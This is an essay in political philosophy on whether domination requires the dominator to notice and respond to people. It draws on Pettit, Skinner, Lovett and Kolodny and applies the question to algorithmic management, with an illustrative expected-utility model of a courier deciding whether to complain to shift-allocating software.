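# Must an AI notice and react to people in order to dominate them?

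## Domination, and why people under it watch what they say

In political philosophy, one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never uses that power. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, the master of an enslaved person. The idea is central to what scholars call the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Republicans in this sense hold that a person with a master is not free, even if the master is lenient. The tradition runs from Roman lawyers and historians through the Italian city republics and the English Parliament's quarrel with Charles I to the American Revolution. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner did most to revive it in recent decades.

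The masters, kings, husbands and employers in this literature can all see what the people beneath them do and guess what they think, and those people learn to watch what they say. The older writers could take this awareness for granted, so they had little reason to ask whether a party must notice and react to individuals in order to dominate them, or whether having the power is enough. The question arises now because software exercises some of the same powers, over shifts and pay for instance, and much of it cannot guess at anyone's thoughts.

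### The master who leaves people alone

The argument depends on what counts as interference. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) considers a single choice among a few options. Another agent interferes with the choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it to the person, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Someone who runs over your bicycle removes the option of riding it, someone who knifes the tyre replaces that option with the worse one of riding after a repair, and someone who convinces you that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. Penalties count as replacement, because an employee who would be dismissed for speaking out no longer has the option of speaking out and keeping the job.

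In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Pettit describes a Roman image of an enslaved man whose kindly master lets him do more or less as he likes. The master is also gullible, and the man can easily outwit him. Day to day, nobody stops the enslaved man from doing anything.

If freedom is the absence of interference, the man is free, or very nearly. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern statement of this view, and *A Third Concept of Liberty* (Skinner, 2002) quotes his summary: "The wider the area of non-interference the wider my freedom." The Romans held that such a man is not free, because he acts only with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow. They understood freedom as non-domination, which a master's kindness does not provide.

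The two views also disagree about cases outside slave societies. Pettit's example from the 1760s is the British Parliament, which repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The repeal satisfied colonists who objected only to interference, but on the republican view Parliament still dominated them because it could tax them again at will. Likewise, a factory owner who could push his workers around dominates them even if he happens not to do it. Because the republican objection is to the power itself, a promise to use it gently is not enough. There must be a check that the powerful party does not control, such as a law with penalties or sometimes, in Pettit's view, a social norm strong enough to keep the rich or the well-placed from using their advantages.

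Pettit reserves the serious complaint of domination for power over what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking and associating, moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. Another café customer who can take the last seat before you has power over one of your choices, but a trivial one. On his account, a party must also have the means to interfere now; one that might acquire them some day does not yet dominate. The person under domination need not know about it, so someone who learns years later that another party had this hold on them was unfree all along. The dominator, he holds, must know it has the power, because a party ignorant of its own means could not really use them, but this requires no insight into the other person's mind.

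### The eyeball test

No legal system can shield everyone from every power, so republicans need a standard for how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, under which people have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power of interference giving them good reason for fear or deference.

The words "good reason" limit which cases count under the test. In *Just Freedom*, a book from which Bookforum quotes the test, Pettit sets aside cases of "excessive timidity or the like". A timid person may lower her eyes and still be free if she has full legal protection, while someone without protection may be unfree even if he defiantly stares the master down. People may also defer to win affection or patronage, which is a reason that does not come from another's power to interfere. Applying the test therefore means looking at what the other party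 could do to people and whether anything would stop it, rather than asking them how they feel.

Outward signs of rank don't reliably show whether people are dominated. Mounk recalls that when he studied at Cambridge, the fellows dined at a raised table and walked on lawns closed to students, but his supervisor pressed him to disagree. Later he was an assistant director in a German theatre where everyone used the informal form of address and drank beer together, yet he felt that contradicting his boss, the director, about a football match would go badly for him. He kept quiet because of what he sensed the director could do. One man's memories of two institutions prove little, but they fit the distinction between signs of rank and power over others.

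### Anticipation

People who live under a power like this often change their conduct in advance to suit how the powerful party might react. In this report, this is called anticipation. The two forms that matter most are self-censorship, which is holding back speech or action for fear of the reaction, and ingratiation, which is trying to win the powerful party's favour, for example by flattery.

Consider an employee whose employer can fire her at will. In Pettit's version, the employer could dismiss her for speaking for or against the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so she speaks only with his permission. Suppose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in a similar case, that he has never threatened her but she has seen him fire other people. If he fired her, she would have to look for work with a bad mark on her record. So she leaves a remark out of a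 meeting, decides against signing a petition, and rates his ideas more highly than she would a colleague's, although he has not interfered with her.

A tenant may do the same if he rents by the month from a landlord who can end the tenancy without giving a reason. When the boiler fails in November, he could complain to the local authority, but he needs the flat in January, so he pays for the repair himself and sends the landlord a friendly card at the new year. The landlord may be a decent man who would have fixed the boiler the same afternoon, but the tenant cannot be sure of that, so it is safer for him to be pleasant than to complain.

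Skinner, drawing on the Roman historians, points out that people who depend on someone's power do not feel free to say some things or to leave others unsaid. His most vivid case is the Roman Senate under the emperor Tiberius. According to Tacitus, the senators competed to propose the most abject motions, although Tiberius had not threatened them, and he used to leave the building remarking in Greek on how ready these men were for servitude. If Tacitus is right, the flattery went beyond anything the emperor asked for, and it disgusted him. Tacitus was hostile to Tiberius and wrote long after the events, so the scene is better as a description of how dependence can produce flattery than as proof of how often it does.

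### Four abilities behind a reaction

The tenant is guessing how the landlord will react, and the landlord needs four abilities to do so. Together they make up strategic responsiveness, the ability to notice what a person does or thinks and to treat that person differently because of it.

The landlord must be able to detect what tenants do. If the local authority keeps complaints anonymous and the building has a dozen flats, he may never learn who complained. He may also be able to infer what a tenant believes, wants or feels. For example, he might see a tenants' union leaflet on a man's hall table and conclude that the man will be trouble, though he has done nothing yet. The landlord must also change how he treats tenants in response to what he learns. Raising the rent of the man with the leaflet is such a response, but raising every rent by the same percentage each spring is not, however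 much the landlord knows about his tenants. Finally, tenants must know that he does this. If he punishes complainers and no tenant ever finds out why the rents differ, people suffer for speaking up but don't learn to keep quiet.

A reputation for responding can also be almost enough by itself to make people watch what they say. A landlord with a fearsome reputation may have the quietest tenants on the street even if he has no idea what goes on in his building. People adjust to what they believe about the powerful party, and that belief can be false.

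It matters a good deal whether the reaction is to conduct, meaning what a person does, or to attitude, meaning what the person is taken to believe, want or feel. A speed camera responds to conduct. It registers the speed and a fine follows, whether the driver felt contempt for the law or was late for a funeral. A manager who passes over an employee for suspected disloyalty is responding to attitude. The driver can avoid the fine by slowing down, but the employee has no such simple remedy, since her tone of voice, lack of enthusiasm or silence may give her away. People mostly use ingratiation when they are judged on attitude, though they might well learn to flatter a machine that scored words of praise.

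### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that domination and responsiveness go together could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The constitutive claim is that responsiveness is part of what domination is. If it is true, a party that cannot tell people apart, or cannot treat them differently, does not dominate them, however much it could take from them. The kindly master does not refute this claim, even though he is easily fooled about what happens in his house and the Romans still portrayed him as a master. He could start paying attention tomorrow, just as he could stop being kind. A clear test would need a party that has power over people but lacks the ability to notice and react to them, and human masters have that ability.

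The causal claim is that responsiveness produces the self-censorship and flattery, which could be true even if domination itself requires only power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a useful case from the political scientist Ian Shapiro. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who hunted for communists in the 1950s, had the same power over Americans on the right and the left, but those on the left had far more reason to fear him. Whether he dominated both groups is disputed among republican political theorists, but that hardly matters for the causal claim. People on the left had more reason to keep quiet because he chose to go after them. Establishing the claim would require comparisons like this one, with power held fixed and responsiveness varied.

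A weaker, evidential claim is that responsiveness is a sign that a dominator is present. This is partly right, since a party that singles out critics for worse treatment evidently has some means of treating them worse. But friends also respond to one another's moods without having any real power over each other, and a dominator may leave its power unused for years. The behaviour of the people under domination is no more reliable as a sign. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, the political theorist Cécile Laborde (2024) describes enslaved people who try to anticipate a master's wishes, ingratiate themselves and limit their ambitions. She grants that such behaviour helps an observer detect unfreedom, but denies that unfreedom consists of it. An enslaved person who doesn't know his status is still unfree, and a free woman who wrongly believes she is enslaved is still free. Laborde applies the same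 reasoning to the eyeball test, arguing that failing it may be a symptom of domination but does not constitute it.

If an experiment found that a machine treated people worse when it took them to be hostile, and people knew that it did, the finding would bear on the causal claim but not on the constitutive one. Conversely, a proof that domination requires only power would not show that anyone will watch what they say under a power that neither notices nor reacts to them.

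### Why AI raises the question

A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training it answers questions and follows instructions, and when developers connect it to other software it can also send messages, change records and carry out tasks. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The landlord used it when he predicted a complaint from a leaflet. Inferring someone's attitude requires theory of mind, and tests are needed to find out how far language models have it.

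Software can have power over people whether or not it must notice and react to them to count as dominating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the economist Yanis Varoufakis's example of "algo-bosses," software in warehousing and delivery work that assigns workloads and cuts the paid hours of workers who miss its efficiency standards, or fires them. The workers usually cannot contest these decisions. Many republicans would reply that the company dominates these workers, and that the software is only its tool, like a master's whip.

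A machine might allot more than work. Mounk is concerned about banks, airlines and payment processors that can cut off customers over their political views. He suggests that even a rare penalty can make people worried enough to hold back, particularly when nobody knows what will be punished. He has firms run by people in mind, but a firm or a welfare office could hand the same decisions to an AI system. Anyone who wanted the account or payment would then have to work out what, if anything, the system reacts to.

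The answer might differ greatly between systems. A program that tracks only how many parcels a worker packs each hour responds to what the worker does, and the worker gains nothing by being agreeable to it. If the firm gives the same job to a language model that also uses the worker's messages, a resentful message could get the worker different shifts than a cheerful one. Whether it would is an empirical question, but a worker who thought it possible would already have a reason to sound cheerful.

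## Self-censorship and flattery in republican theory

An employee keeps a remark to herself in a meeting because her boss could fire her. Republican theorists agree that something is wrong with her situation but disagree about how her silence bears on it. For Skinner, knowing that she depends on her boss's goodwill already limits her liberty, and she acts under that limit when she stays silent. Her anticipation of the boss's reaction is therefore part of her loss of freedom. Pettit, like Laborde, would say that she is unfree because of what her boss could do to her, and that she would be just as unfree if the thought had never crossed her mind. On Pettit's view, her anticipation is at most a sign that she is unfree.

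### Knowing that one depends on another

Skinner takes his view from the lawyers and pamphleteers who opposed Charles I. In 1640 one of them, Henry Parker, attacked Ship Money, which the king had turned into a general levy without Parliament's consent. Besides the cost, Parker objected that if the king alone could judge how much to charge and how often, his subjects could only "presume well" of him, and he asked how they then differed from bondsmen. In 1628 members of the Commons had made a similar complaint about the king's claim to imprison people without showing cause. The lawyer Henry Sherfield said that a freeman under such a power was worse off than a villein, or medieval serf, who at least had his personal liberty.

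Skinner insists that these writers thought people who know they live under a king who can cancel their rights already have fewer choices, even if he never interferes or hints that he might. This is a stronger claim than that such rights are more likely to disappear. Skinner adds in a note that both the dependence and the awareness of it are necessary.

Berlin had considered this idea and rejected it. He thought we can call someone's liberty restricted only if we can point to an intruder or some actual hindrance. Skinner replies by considering threats. Most people who define freedom as non-interference accept that a highwayman reduces a traveller's freedom when he demands money at gunpoint. The highwayman hasn't touched the traveller, who considers his options and hands over the purse, so the constraint works through the traveller's own judgement. A senator who keeps an opinion to himself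 under an emperor also considers his options and chooses differently than he otherwise would. Skinner argues that if we count the traveller as less free, we can't refuse to count the senator merely because he is holding himself back.

This removes one objection, but it does not show that the two cases are alike in every relevant way. Someone could still object that the highwayman did something to the traveller, while the emperor has done nothing to the senator. As Skinner acknowledges, the argument also has no force against those who follow Hobbes in thinking that even threats leave people free.

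In another note, Skinner writes that people are under no constraint at all if they know their absolute ruler will never interfere. Any chance of interference puts them under some pressure, and he suggests that this pressure equals the probability of interference multiplied by the harm people expect from it. A small chance of exile could then weigh as much as a large chance of a fine. The ruler's habits therefore matter, because a critic has to expect a higher probability of interference from a ruler with a record of singling out critics than from an equally powerful ruler who pays no attention to anyone.

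The Roman historians gave Skinner a fairly detailed picture of how people behave under this pressure. Talented people hide their talent. Sallust wrote that absolute rulers are more jealous of good men than of bad ones, because they feel that another man's virtue lowers their own standing. A senator whose emperor asks for advice can hardly refuse, and he ends up recommending what the emperor already wants. A few found some room for manoeuvre. The high priest Lucius Piso never voluntarily proposed anything servile and showed restraint when he had no choice. He died a natural death, which Tacitus thought unusual at the time for a man of his rank. Arruntius foresaw a heavier servitude to come and killed himself.

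All these people had rulers who paid attention to them. Sallust's prince can only be jealous of talent he has noticed, and a man like Piso had to choose his words carefully because the emperor might take them as a reproach. These rulers responded to people's attitudes as well as their conduct. Skinner's argument does not strictly need such a ruler, since for him any chance of interference is enough, but his examples of self-censorship and flattery do.

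Skinner's sources also claimed that people decline if they cannot use their best qualities. Sir Thomas Hedley told the Commons in 1610 that if the king could take his subjects' land and goods, they would put little effort into getting what they could not keep, and would grow poor and "base-minded" like peasants abroad. In a shorter version of his lecture in the London Review of Books, Skinner notes that the parliamentary writers popularised new words for this effect, including "dispirited" and "disheartened." Hedley and Parker were arguing against the Crown, and their remarks about foreign peasants are weak evidence. Hedley's explanation is still interesting because it does not involve anyone watching. People may stop working for what a ruler can seize even if he seizes it at random and flattering him would not help.

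### Domination that nobody has noticed

Pettit agrees with Skinner that domination usually frightens people. When one party has power over another, both normally know it, and each knows that the other knows. The weaker party then has a motive for fear or deference as well as a good reason for it. But in his 2026 paper Pettit calls the connection between domination and fear contingent, meaning that it usually holds but could fail in any case.

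Suppose a tenant believes that her lease runs for five years. She has never read the clause that lets the landlord end it at a week's notice, though he knows about it. She complains about the boiler, argues with him over the rent and makes no effort to please him. For Pettit, the landlord still dominates her. For Skinner, if we read his notes literally, her dependence has not yet limited her liberty, because she does not know about it.

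She also fails the eyeball test, because she has good reason for fear or deference, although that reason cannot motivate her until she learns of the clause. Looking the landlord in the eye every month is evidence only of what she believes.

I find it hard to say that she loses her freedom by reading her lease, since the landlord can do the same things to her before and after. Skinner could answer that reading it changes what she feels able to say to him the next morning. He would be right, and that is the better explanation of why she starts sending cards. But it explains her conduct rather than her position, and the landlord already had his full hold on her before her conduct changed. The unread lease therefore counts in Pettit's favour on whether anticipation is part of domination.

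Skinner and Pettit also disagree about a ruler who will certainly never interfere. Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about a powerful party. One is the chance that it will use its power, and this worry should grow or shrink with the probability. The other is that one is in its power, and this worry remains however small the probability becomes. Skinner's formula measures the chance of harm, so it falls to zero when that chance does, but Pettit's second reason still applies.

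### The flattered door-keeper

Pettit's best-known argument for this position is about flattery. He made it against Berlin in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), and he took its form from one of Berlin's own arguments.

Hobbes defined a free man as one whom nothing hinders from doing what he has a will to do. Berlin saw that, on this definition, people could become free by giving up the wants that others frustrate. A prisoner could free himself by coming to like his cell. Since that is absurd, Berlin concluded that freedom requires all of a person's options to be open, including the ones the person does not want. He compared options to doors, which must all be open, whichever one a person pushes.

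Pettit accepts all of this and then adds a door-keeper. The argument runs as follows:

1. A man can choose between door A and door B, but a door-keeper can shut either of them at will and with impunity.
2. The keeper dislikes the man and is going to shut B. By Berlin's standard the man is not free in this choice.
3. If the keeper comes to like him and leaves both doors open, then by Berlin's standard the man is free.
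4. The man can bring this about by flattering the keeper.
5. So by Berlin's standard the man can make himself free by flattery, which is as absurd as the prisoner who frees himself by liking his cell.

Pettit concludes that freedom requires open doors and no door-keeper. The prisoner is supposed to gain freedom by changing what he wants, and the flatterer by changing how the door-keeper feels about him, but in both stories the obstacle remains.

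The philosopher M. Victoria Costa makes the same point about women who avoid men's interference by ingratiating themselves. A wife may be so skilled at managing her husband's moods that he never stops her from doing anything. He still dominates her, and she has had to learn this skill because he does. An observer who counted only his interventions would conclude that she is free.

Defenders of freedom as non-interference have a good reply, which the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer developed. They measure a person's freedom by the combinations of actions open to that person. Suppose the keeper opens B only to those who praise him. Then the man can praise the keeper and go through B, but he cannot go through B without praising him, because the keeper would keep it closed. Carter and Kramer therefore need not say that the flatterer has made himself free. He got through the door, but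 his flattery is evidence that he had already lost every combination in which he goes through without praising the keeper.

The philosopher Jonah Goldwater goes further, arguing that the cases republicans describe as unfreedom without interference all contain actual interference, so explaining them doesn't require a second idea of freedom. Carter had earlier read Skinner similarly, as offering useful hypotheses about how to make non-interference last. Skinner rejected this reading, writing that he was describing the predicament of people who recognise that they are subject to someone else's will, not how durable non-interference is.

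Pettit answers these replies in *Freedom and Probability* (2008), an article against Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, who had proposed that republicans should think about freedom in terms of how probable interference is. For Pettit, making interference improbable is not the same as escaping another's will. Flattery might please the keeper so much that he almost never shuts a door on anyone, but he would still be in charge of the doors. A legal right of way might make interference just as improbable by taking the decision out of his hands. Someone who looked only at the probability would miss this difference.

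I think Carter and Kramer are right on the narrower point. When Berlin's standard is applied to combinations, the flatterer is less free, so the absurd result that Pettit derives from the standard does not follow. They still disagree with Pettit about cases in which nobody has to flatter. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subdue his neighbours but has no wish to, and who prefers to live by himself in the hills. The neighbours do not bow to him or watch what they say, so the argument about flattery cannot settle whether they are free. Kramer holds that their freedom is intact so long as the giant is practically certain to leave them alone. Pettit must say that they live at the giant's discretion if only his temperament holds him back.

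### What the argument needs from the door-keeper

Step 4 works only if flattery can move the keeper. If he instead tosses a coin each morning to decide whether B will open, and never looks at the people waiting, nobody can win him over. Berlin is then not committed to saying that anyone can become free by flattery, so the absurd conclusion does not follow.

A keeper who responds only to conduct raises a different difficulty. Suppose he shuts door B to anyone who has walked on the grass. A visitor can keep the door open by staying on the path, but Berlin can easily say that the visitor has lost the option of crossing the lawn and then using B. Staying on the path is also not demeaning in the way that flattering the keeper is. Pettit's example is persuasive partly because the flatterer has to please someone, and a person can only please a party that cares how others regard it, or at least acts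 as if it does.

The coin-tossing keeper may still dominate the man. He could put the coin away tomorrow and shut B for good, so the man still goes through only with the keeper's permission. Republicans can support this with the older argument about the kindly master, which requires only that the person in power could turn against the man, whether or not the man can influence him. But Berlin would deny that such power makes anyone unfree before it is used, whereas he had to take the flattery argument seriously because it was modelled on his own. Where flattery is useless, republicans may still be right about domination, but they lose one of their better arguments for it.

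### Lovett's strategic relation

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which another person or group wields arbitrary power over them. The harder it would be for them to leave the relationship, the more they depend on it. Lovett holds that two parties have a social relationship only if they are strategically related.

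The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Two parties are usually called strategically related when the best course for each depends partly on what the other does. Chess players are an example. A walker and a rainstorm are not, because the walker plans around the rain but has no effect on it.

If we take Lovett's condition in this sense, the dependence has to be mutual, so the powerful party's best course must depend partly on what the weaker party does. Most familiar dominators easily meet this condition. Even the gullible Roman master lives off his slaves' work and has to reckon with the chance that they will run away. The condition would exclude a power that neither wants nor fears anything from people, such as an artillery battery that shells a valley on a fixed timetable whatever the villagers do. A looser reading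 would require only that the weaker party has to plan around the stronger, so the battery would qualify too. But anyone in another's power has reason to plan around it, so nearly every case of power would meet the looser condition. The mutual reading therefore seems more natural.

Even on the mutual reading, the powerful party does not need to understand anyone's attitudes. A landowner who counts the sacks each evening and cuts rations when there are too few is responding to what his labourers do, though he may have no idea whether they hate him. One party's best course can depend on another's conduct without either reasoning about what the other wants and expects, although game theorists often assume that both do.

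According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022) keeps the formula of his earlier book, that to be dominated is to have a master, and holds that only agents can be masters. An agent here is something with a general ability to act intentionally on the basis of its beliefs and desires. Those beliefs and desires could all concern land or money, so an agent need not have beliefs about what other people believe.

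The 2022 book also covers groups that have not yet acted together. The encyclopedia's entry compares a professor facing a class with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The students could drive the professor out if they all tried, but no student has any reason to expect the others to join in. The diners can count on one another and on the staff. Lovett calls them a latent team, a group that has already solved the problem of coordinating, or is about to. The man therefore has good reason to be afraid before anyone speaks to him. He might apologise and keep his eyes down, but this probably wouldn't help him much, because the diners are reacting to the kind of person they take him to be. They have not formed a view of his thoughts, and they don't need one to have him thrown out.

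### Fear and felt inferiority

People also defer to others without being afraid of them. Skinner quotes Tacitus on the crowd that cheered the emperor Otho when he announced that he was going to war. In the 1591 translation, the people shouted "neither for feare nor for love, but onely upon a delight in servility." Tacitus despised the crowd and could not have known its motives. Still, an employee who keeps quiet because he could lose his job differs from one who keeps quiet because he feels that people like him do not contradict people like his boss. A permanent contract would probably lead the first to speak more freely, but it might not change the second, at least for some years.

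Felt inferiority may also come from no particular person. The political theorist Sharon Krause gives the example of her mother, who insisted that she take smaller, more ladylike steps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of the case, a patriarchal ideology may dominate both mother and daughter. Pettit and Lovett would resist that description because they think norms and ideologies help some people dominate others but do not themselves dominate anyone. Their view fits a woman who walks carefully because her husband will punish her if she doesn't, but it is less convincing for a woman who lives alone and still shortens her stride.

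The philosopher Niko Kolodny builds his theory around inferiority, or subordination, which means being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. This summary of his book *The Pecking Order* (2023) follows the one in Pettit's 2026 paper, which responds to the book. One person can rank below another by being in the other's power, by having less power than the other over third parties, or by getting less respect and consideration for no good reason. Kolodny takes caste and bondage as the extreme cases, and he does not see a serious complaint in a gap that is brief, easy to escape or confined to one part of life.

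The largest difference from domination is that greater power does not subordinate anyone until at least one of the parties is aware of it. This can happen through either party. The stronger may use the power, or endorse it by welcoming the gap between them. The weaker may submit by fearing its use, or by being grateful that it is not used. Pettit therefore treats a slave's gratitude to a kindly master as a result of domination, which could exist without it, while for Kolodny that gratitude can be part of what makes the slave an inferior. Kolodny even allows that power people merely believe in can be enough to subordinate.

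On this account, the tenant with the unread clause is therefore not subordinate to her landlord, so long as he never lets his advantage show. That may be the right description of her life until she reads the lease. But Pettit points out that, on this theory, either party can apparently end the subordination by a change of attitude, the stronger by refusing to use or endorse the power and the weaker by refusing to submit. If a slave were neither afraid nor grateful, and his master neither used his power nor enjoyed having it, the slave would no longer be the master's inferior in Kolodny's sense, but the master could still sell him in the morning. Kolodny can reply that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right, as he accepts. He thinks that inferiority is the more obvious wrong, and he confines it to relations between individual human beings.

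Kolodny and Pettit disagree partly over what words like "mastery" and "servitude" mean. Kolodny says that they have always referred to being subordinate to another person. Pettit says that a master is simply someone with a certain power over others, and that slaves would complain of that power before they complained of their rank. Slavery is wrong in so many ways that both theories condemn it, so less dramatic cases separate them better. In some offices, junior staff stand up when an elderly partner comes in, laugh at his jokes and let him finish, although he retired from management years ago and has no say over anyone's job. If they do this because they feel that he is above them, Kolodny has grounds to object, but Pettit does not, because the partner has no such power over them.

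## A numerical model of when silence pays

The tenant who sends his landlord a friendly card is guessing what might happen if he were less pleasant. The small decision model below can show what someone would have to believe for silence or flattery to make sense. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It covers only people who hold back because they fear a penalty, not those who defer because they feel inferior.

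### The rule of anticipated reactions

The model's idea comes from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who asked in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) why influence is so hard to see. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, had remarked in private that public opinion had forced the Office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that Crowe had forgotten that his colleagues discussed almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to each possible move. Because they usually guessed right, they rarely had to reverse a decision. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. If we can trace even one reversal to a group, that group has probably influenced many other decisions that nobody had to reverse.

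In Friedrich's story, the powerful officials anticipate how others will react, but the less powerful can do the same. A firm that punished one complaint last year may have forty employees who have kept quiet ever since, and a count of punishments would miss all of them.

Later theorists tried to make the rule precise. The political scientist Robert Dahl had held that one party has power over another only if it takes some positive action and there is a demonstrable connection between the two parties. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions, and proposed changing the economist John Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's theory to include it. *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, by the sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986), explains the change. In Harsanyi's theory, people comply because somebody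 promises them a reward or threatens them with a penalty. Nagel instead used subjective expected utility, in which people multiply the value of each possible outcome by how likely they think it is, add up the results and choose the course with the highest total. Someone who expects a penalty may then comply without being threatened.

According to Samuel and Zelditch, people comply when the reward for complying and the penalty for refusing, each multiplied by its expected probability, add up to more than they lose by complying. The model below drops the reward and adds the possibility that someone who complies will be penalized anyway.

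### A courier with a complaint

Suppose a delivery firm uses software to allot shifts. One of its couriers often waits at restaurants without pay, and she is deciding whether to complain through the firm's app. The software sometimes penalises a courier by giving her the worst shifts for a month. The model has four quantities:

- s is the chance of a penalty if she speaks up.
- q is the chance of a penalty if she stays silent.
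- L is what she loses if the penalty comes.
- v is what speaking up is worth to her, including the relief of saying it and the chance that the firm will do something.

If she speaks up, she gains v and can expect to lose sL on average. If she stays silent, she can expect to lose qL. Silence therefore pays when

(s − q)L > v.

Let L be 200 euros and v be 15 euros. Then v/L = 0.075, so she does better to stay silent if complaining raises her chance of a penalty, s − q, by more than 7.5 percentage points.

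Version A of the software hands out penalties at random, so s and q are both 0.10. She can expect to lose 20 euros a month whether or not she complains, so she does better to complain and get the satisfaction, which is worth 15 euros to her. Skinner's measure of pressure, probability times harm, also comes to 20 here. That is a fair measure of what she has to fear from the software, but the risk of a penalty gives her no reason to keep quiet, and it would give her none even if the software penalised half of all couriers every month.

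In Version B, the chance of a penalty is 0.25 for a courier who complains and still 0.10 for one who doesn't. Silence now saves her 0.15 × 200 = 30 euros on average and costs her the 15 euros that complaining was worth, so she keeps quiet. Praising the firm wouldn't help her, because the software reacts only to complaints.

The result depends on how well the software identifies who complained. If couriers could complain anonymously and the software identified them only half the time, s would fall to 0.175. Silence would then save exactly 15 euros, and she would have no reason to prefer either course.

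Version C penalises complaints and also reads the tone of couriers' messages. If a courier who has not complained sends praise, her chance of a penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Praise is therefore worth 0.06 × 200 = 12 euros to her, and she will send it unless avoiding the effort and embarrassment is worth more than that to her.

Version D also detects half of all feigned praise and penalises those couriers with probability 0.25. A courier who pretends is equally likely to face a penalty probability of 0.04 or 0.25, which averages 0.145. She can expect to lose 29 euros, 9 more than the 20 she would lose by saying nothing.

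| Version | Chance of a penalty if she complains | If she says nothing | If she feigns praise | Her best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Complain |
| B, penalises complaints | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Say nothing |
| C, also reads tone | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Say nothing critical, and praise |
| D, also sees through half of all pretence | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.145 | Say nothing |

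### Conduct, signs of attitude, and attitude

Version B silences the courier without any information about what she thinks. Self-censorship requires only that the powerful party can tell who has spoken up and treats those people worse. A program that checked whether a complaint form had arrived could do this.

A more elaborate model gives the same result for a whole population. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models an authority that observes what people say and punishes dissent beyond a limit it sets. It is more likely to notice stronger dissent. People differ in how much dissent they want to express and in boldness, meaning how much they value expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. The authority sees only what they do. Even so, it can silence any population by tolerating nothing, observing everything and credibly threatening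 a penalty large enough to outweigh the boldest person's wish to speak. Because everyone keeps quiet, it never has to carry out the threat.

When the authority in that model gives every infraction the same penalty, a person speaks out under the same condition as the courier, but with q equal to zero because the authority never punishes anyone who stays within the limit. Including q is useful because, as Version A shows, penalties that fall on people who obey as often as on critics give nobody a reason to obey.

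Flattery requires more from the powerful party, which must respond to signs of attitude. But Version C need not understand the courier. If it only counted words such as "great" and "thanks," she would still gain by typing them. Pettit's door-keeper must be at least this responsive for flattery to work.

Better detection can also reduce flattery. With the other numbers unchanged, feigned praise stops paying once the software detects more than two in seven pretenders, or about 29 percent. This result depends on the software punishing pretence. If it only ignored the feigned praise it detected and left those couriers at 0.10, flattery under Version D would still be worth 6 euros.

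Under Version D, a courier who sincerely praises the firm does better than one who pretends or says nothing, so long as the software never mistakes her for a pretender. Her chance of a penalty is 0.04, so she can expect to lose 8 euros a month, against 29 for the pretender and 20 for the silent courier. Pretending no longer works, but a silent courier who came to like the firm and praised it would save 12 euros a month. People can't usually change their feelings at will, but they can influence them over time, for example by no longer having coffee with colleagues who grumble, or by making a habit of thinking about the firm's good points. Berlin's prisoner had no such incentive to like his cell, because his jailer did not reward him for it.

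A system that read minds perfectly could also penalise unvoiced resentment. If it gave a resentful courier a 0.25 chance of a penalty whether or not she complained, s and q would be equal again, as they are under Version A. She would have no reason to censor herself, but only because silence no longer protected her. To reduce her risk, she would have to stop feeling resentful.

### A courier who is wrong about the software

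The courier decides based on the chances she believes she faces. Suppose the firm uses Version A, which is random, but she believes it uses Version B. She thinks complaining would raise her chance of a penalty from 0.10 to 0.25, so she stays silent. She gives up 15 euros' worth of satisfaction each month without lowering her actual chance of a penalty. The software does not respond to complaints, but her belief that it does is enough to keep her quiet. Daymude and colleagues find something similar, since their conditions for speaking out still hold when people have only rough estimates of the authority's policy.

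She could easily come to believe this. Samuel and Zelditch list several sources of expectations about a powerful party, including reports from third parties and experience with similar people. If thirty couriers complain in a month under Version A, about three of them will get bad shifts by chance. Those three can tell the other couriers what happened, and the others may not think to ask how many people got bad shifts without complaining.

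Suspicion alone can be enough to silence the courier. If she thinks the firm uses Version B with probability p and Version A otherwise, silence saves her 30p euros on average. Rumour therefore suppresses small criticisms most easily. She would withhold a passing remark worth 3 euros if she put the chance of Version B at just over 10 percent, but would withhold a complaint worth 15 euros only if she thought Version B more likely than not.

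Her mistake is also hard to correct. Samuel and Zelditch argue that expectations tend to maintain themselves, because people act in line with them and only behaviour that conflicts with an expectation changes it. A courier who never complains won't find out that complaining would have been safe. If she instead mistook Version B for Version A, she would complain and also lose an average of 15 euros, but she could learn from the penalties. It might still take her many months to tell a chance of 0.25 from one of 0.10.

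### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the courier can put a value on everything. Fifteen euros is a poor measure of what it means to someone to say that her employer is treating her unfairly, and some people would complain almost whatever the consequences. Samuel and Zelditch point out serious measurement problems in applying expected utility theory. Researchers typically assume that people's estimates average out close to the objective values and probabilities. In the courier's case, this would remove the most interesting result, because anyone who used the firm's real penalty rates under Version A would predict that she complains, when she actually stays silent.

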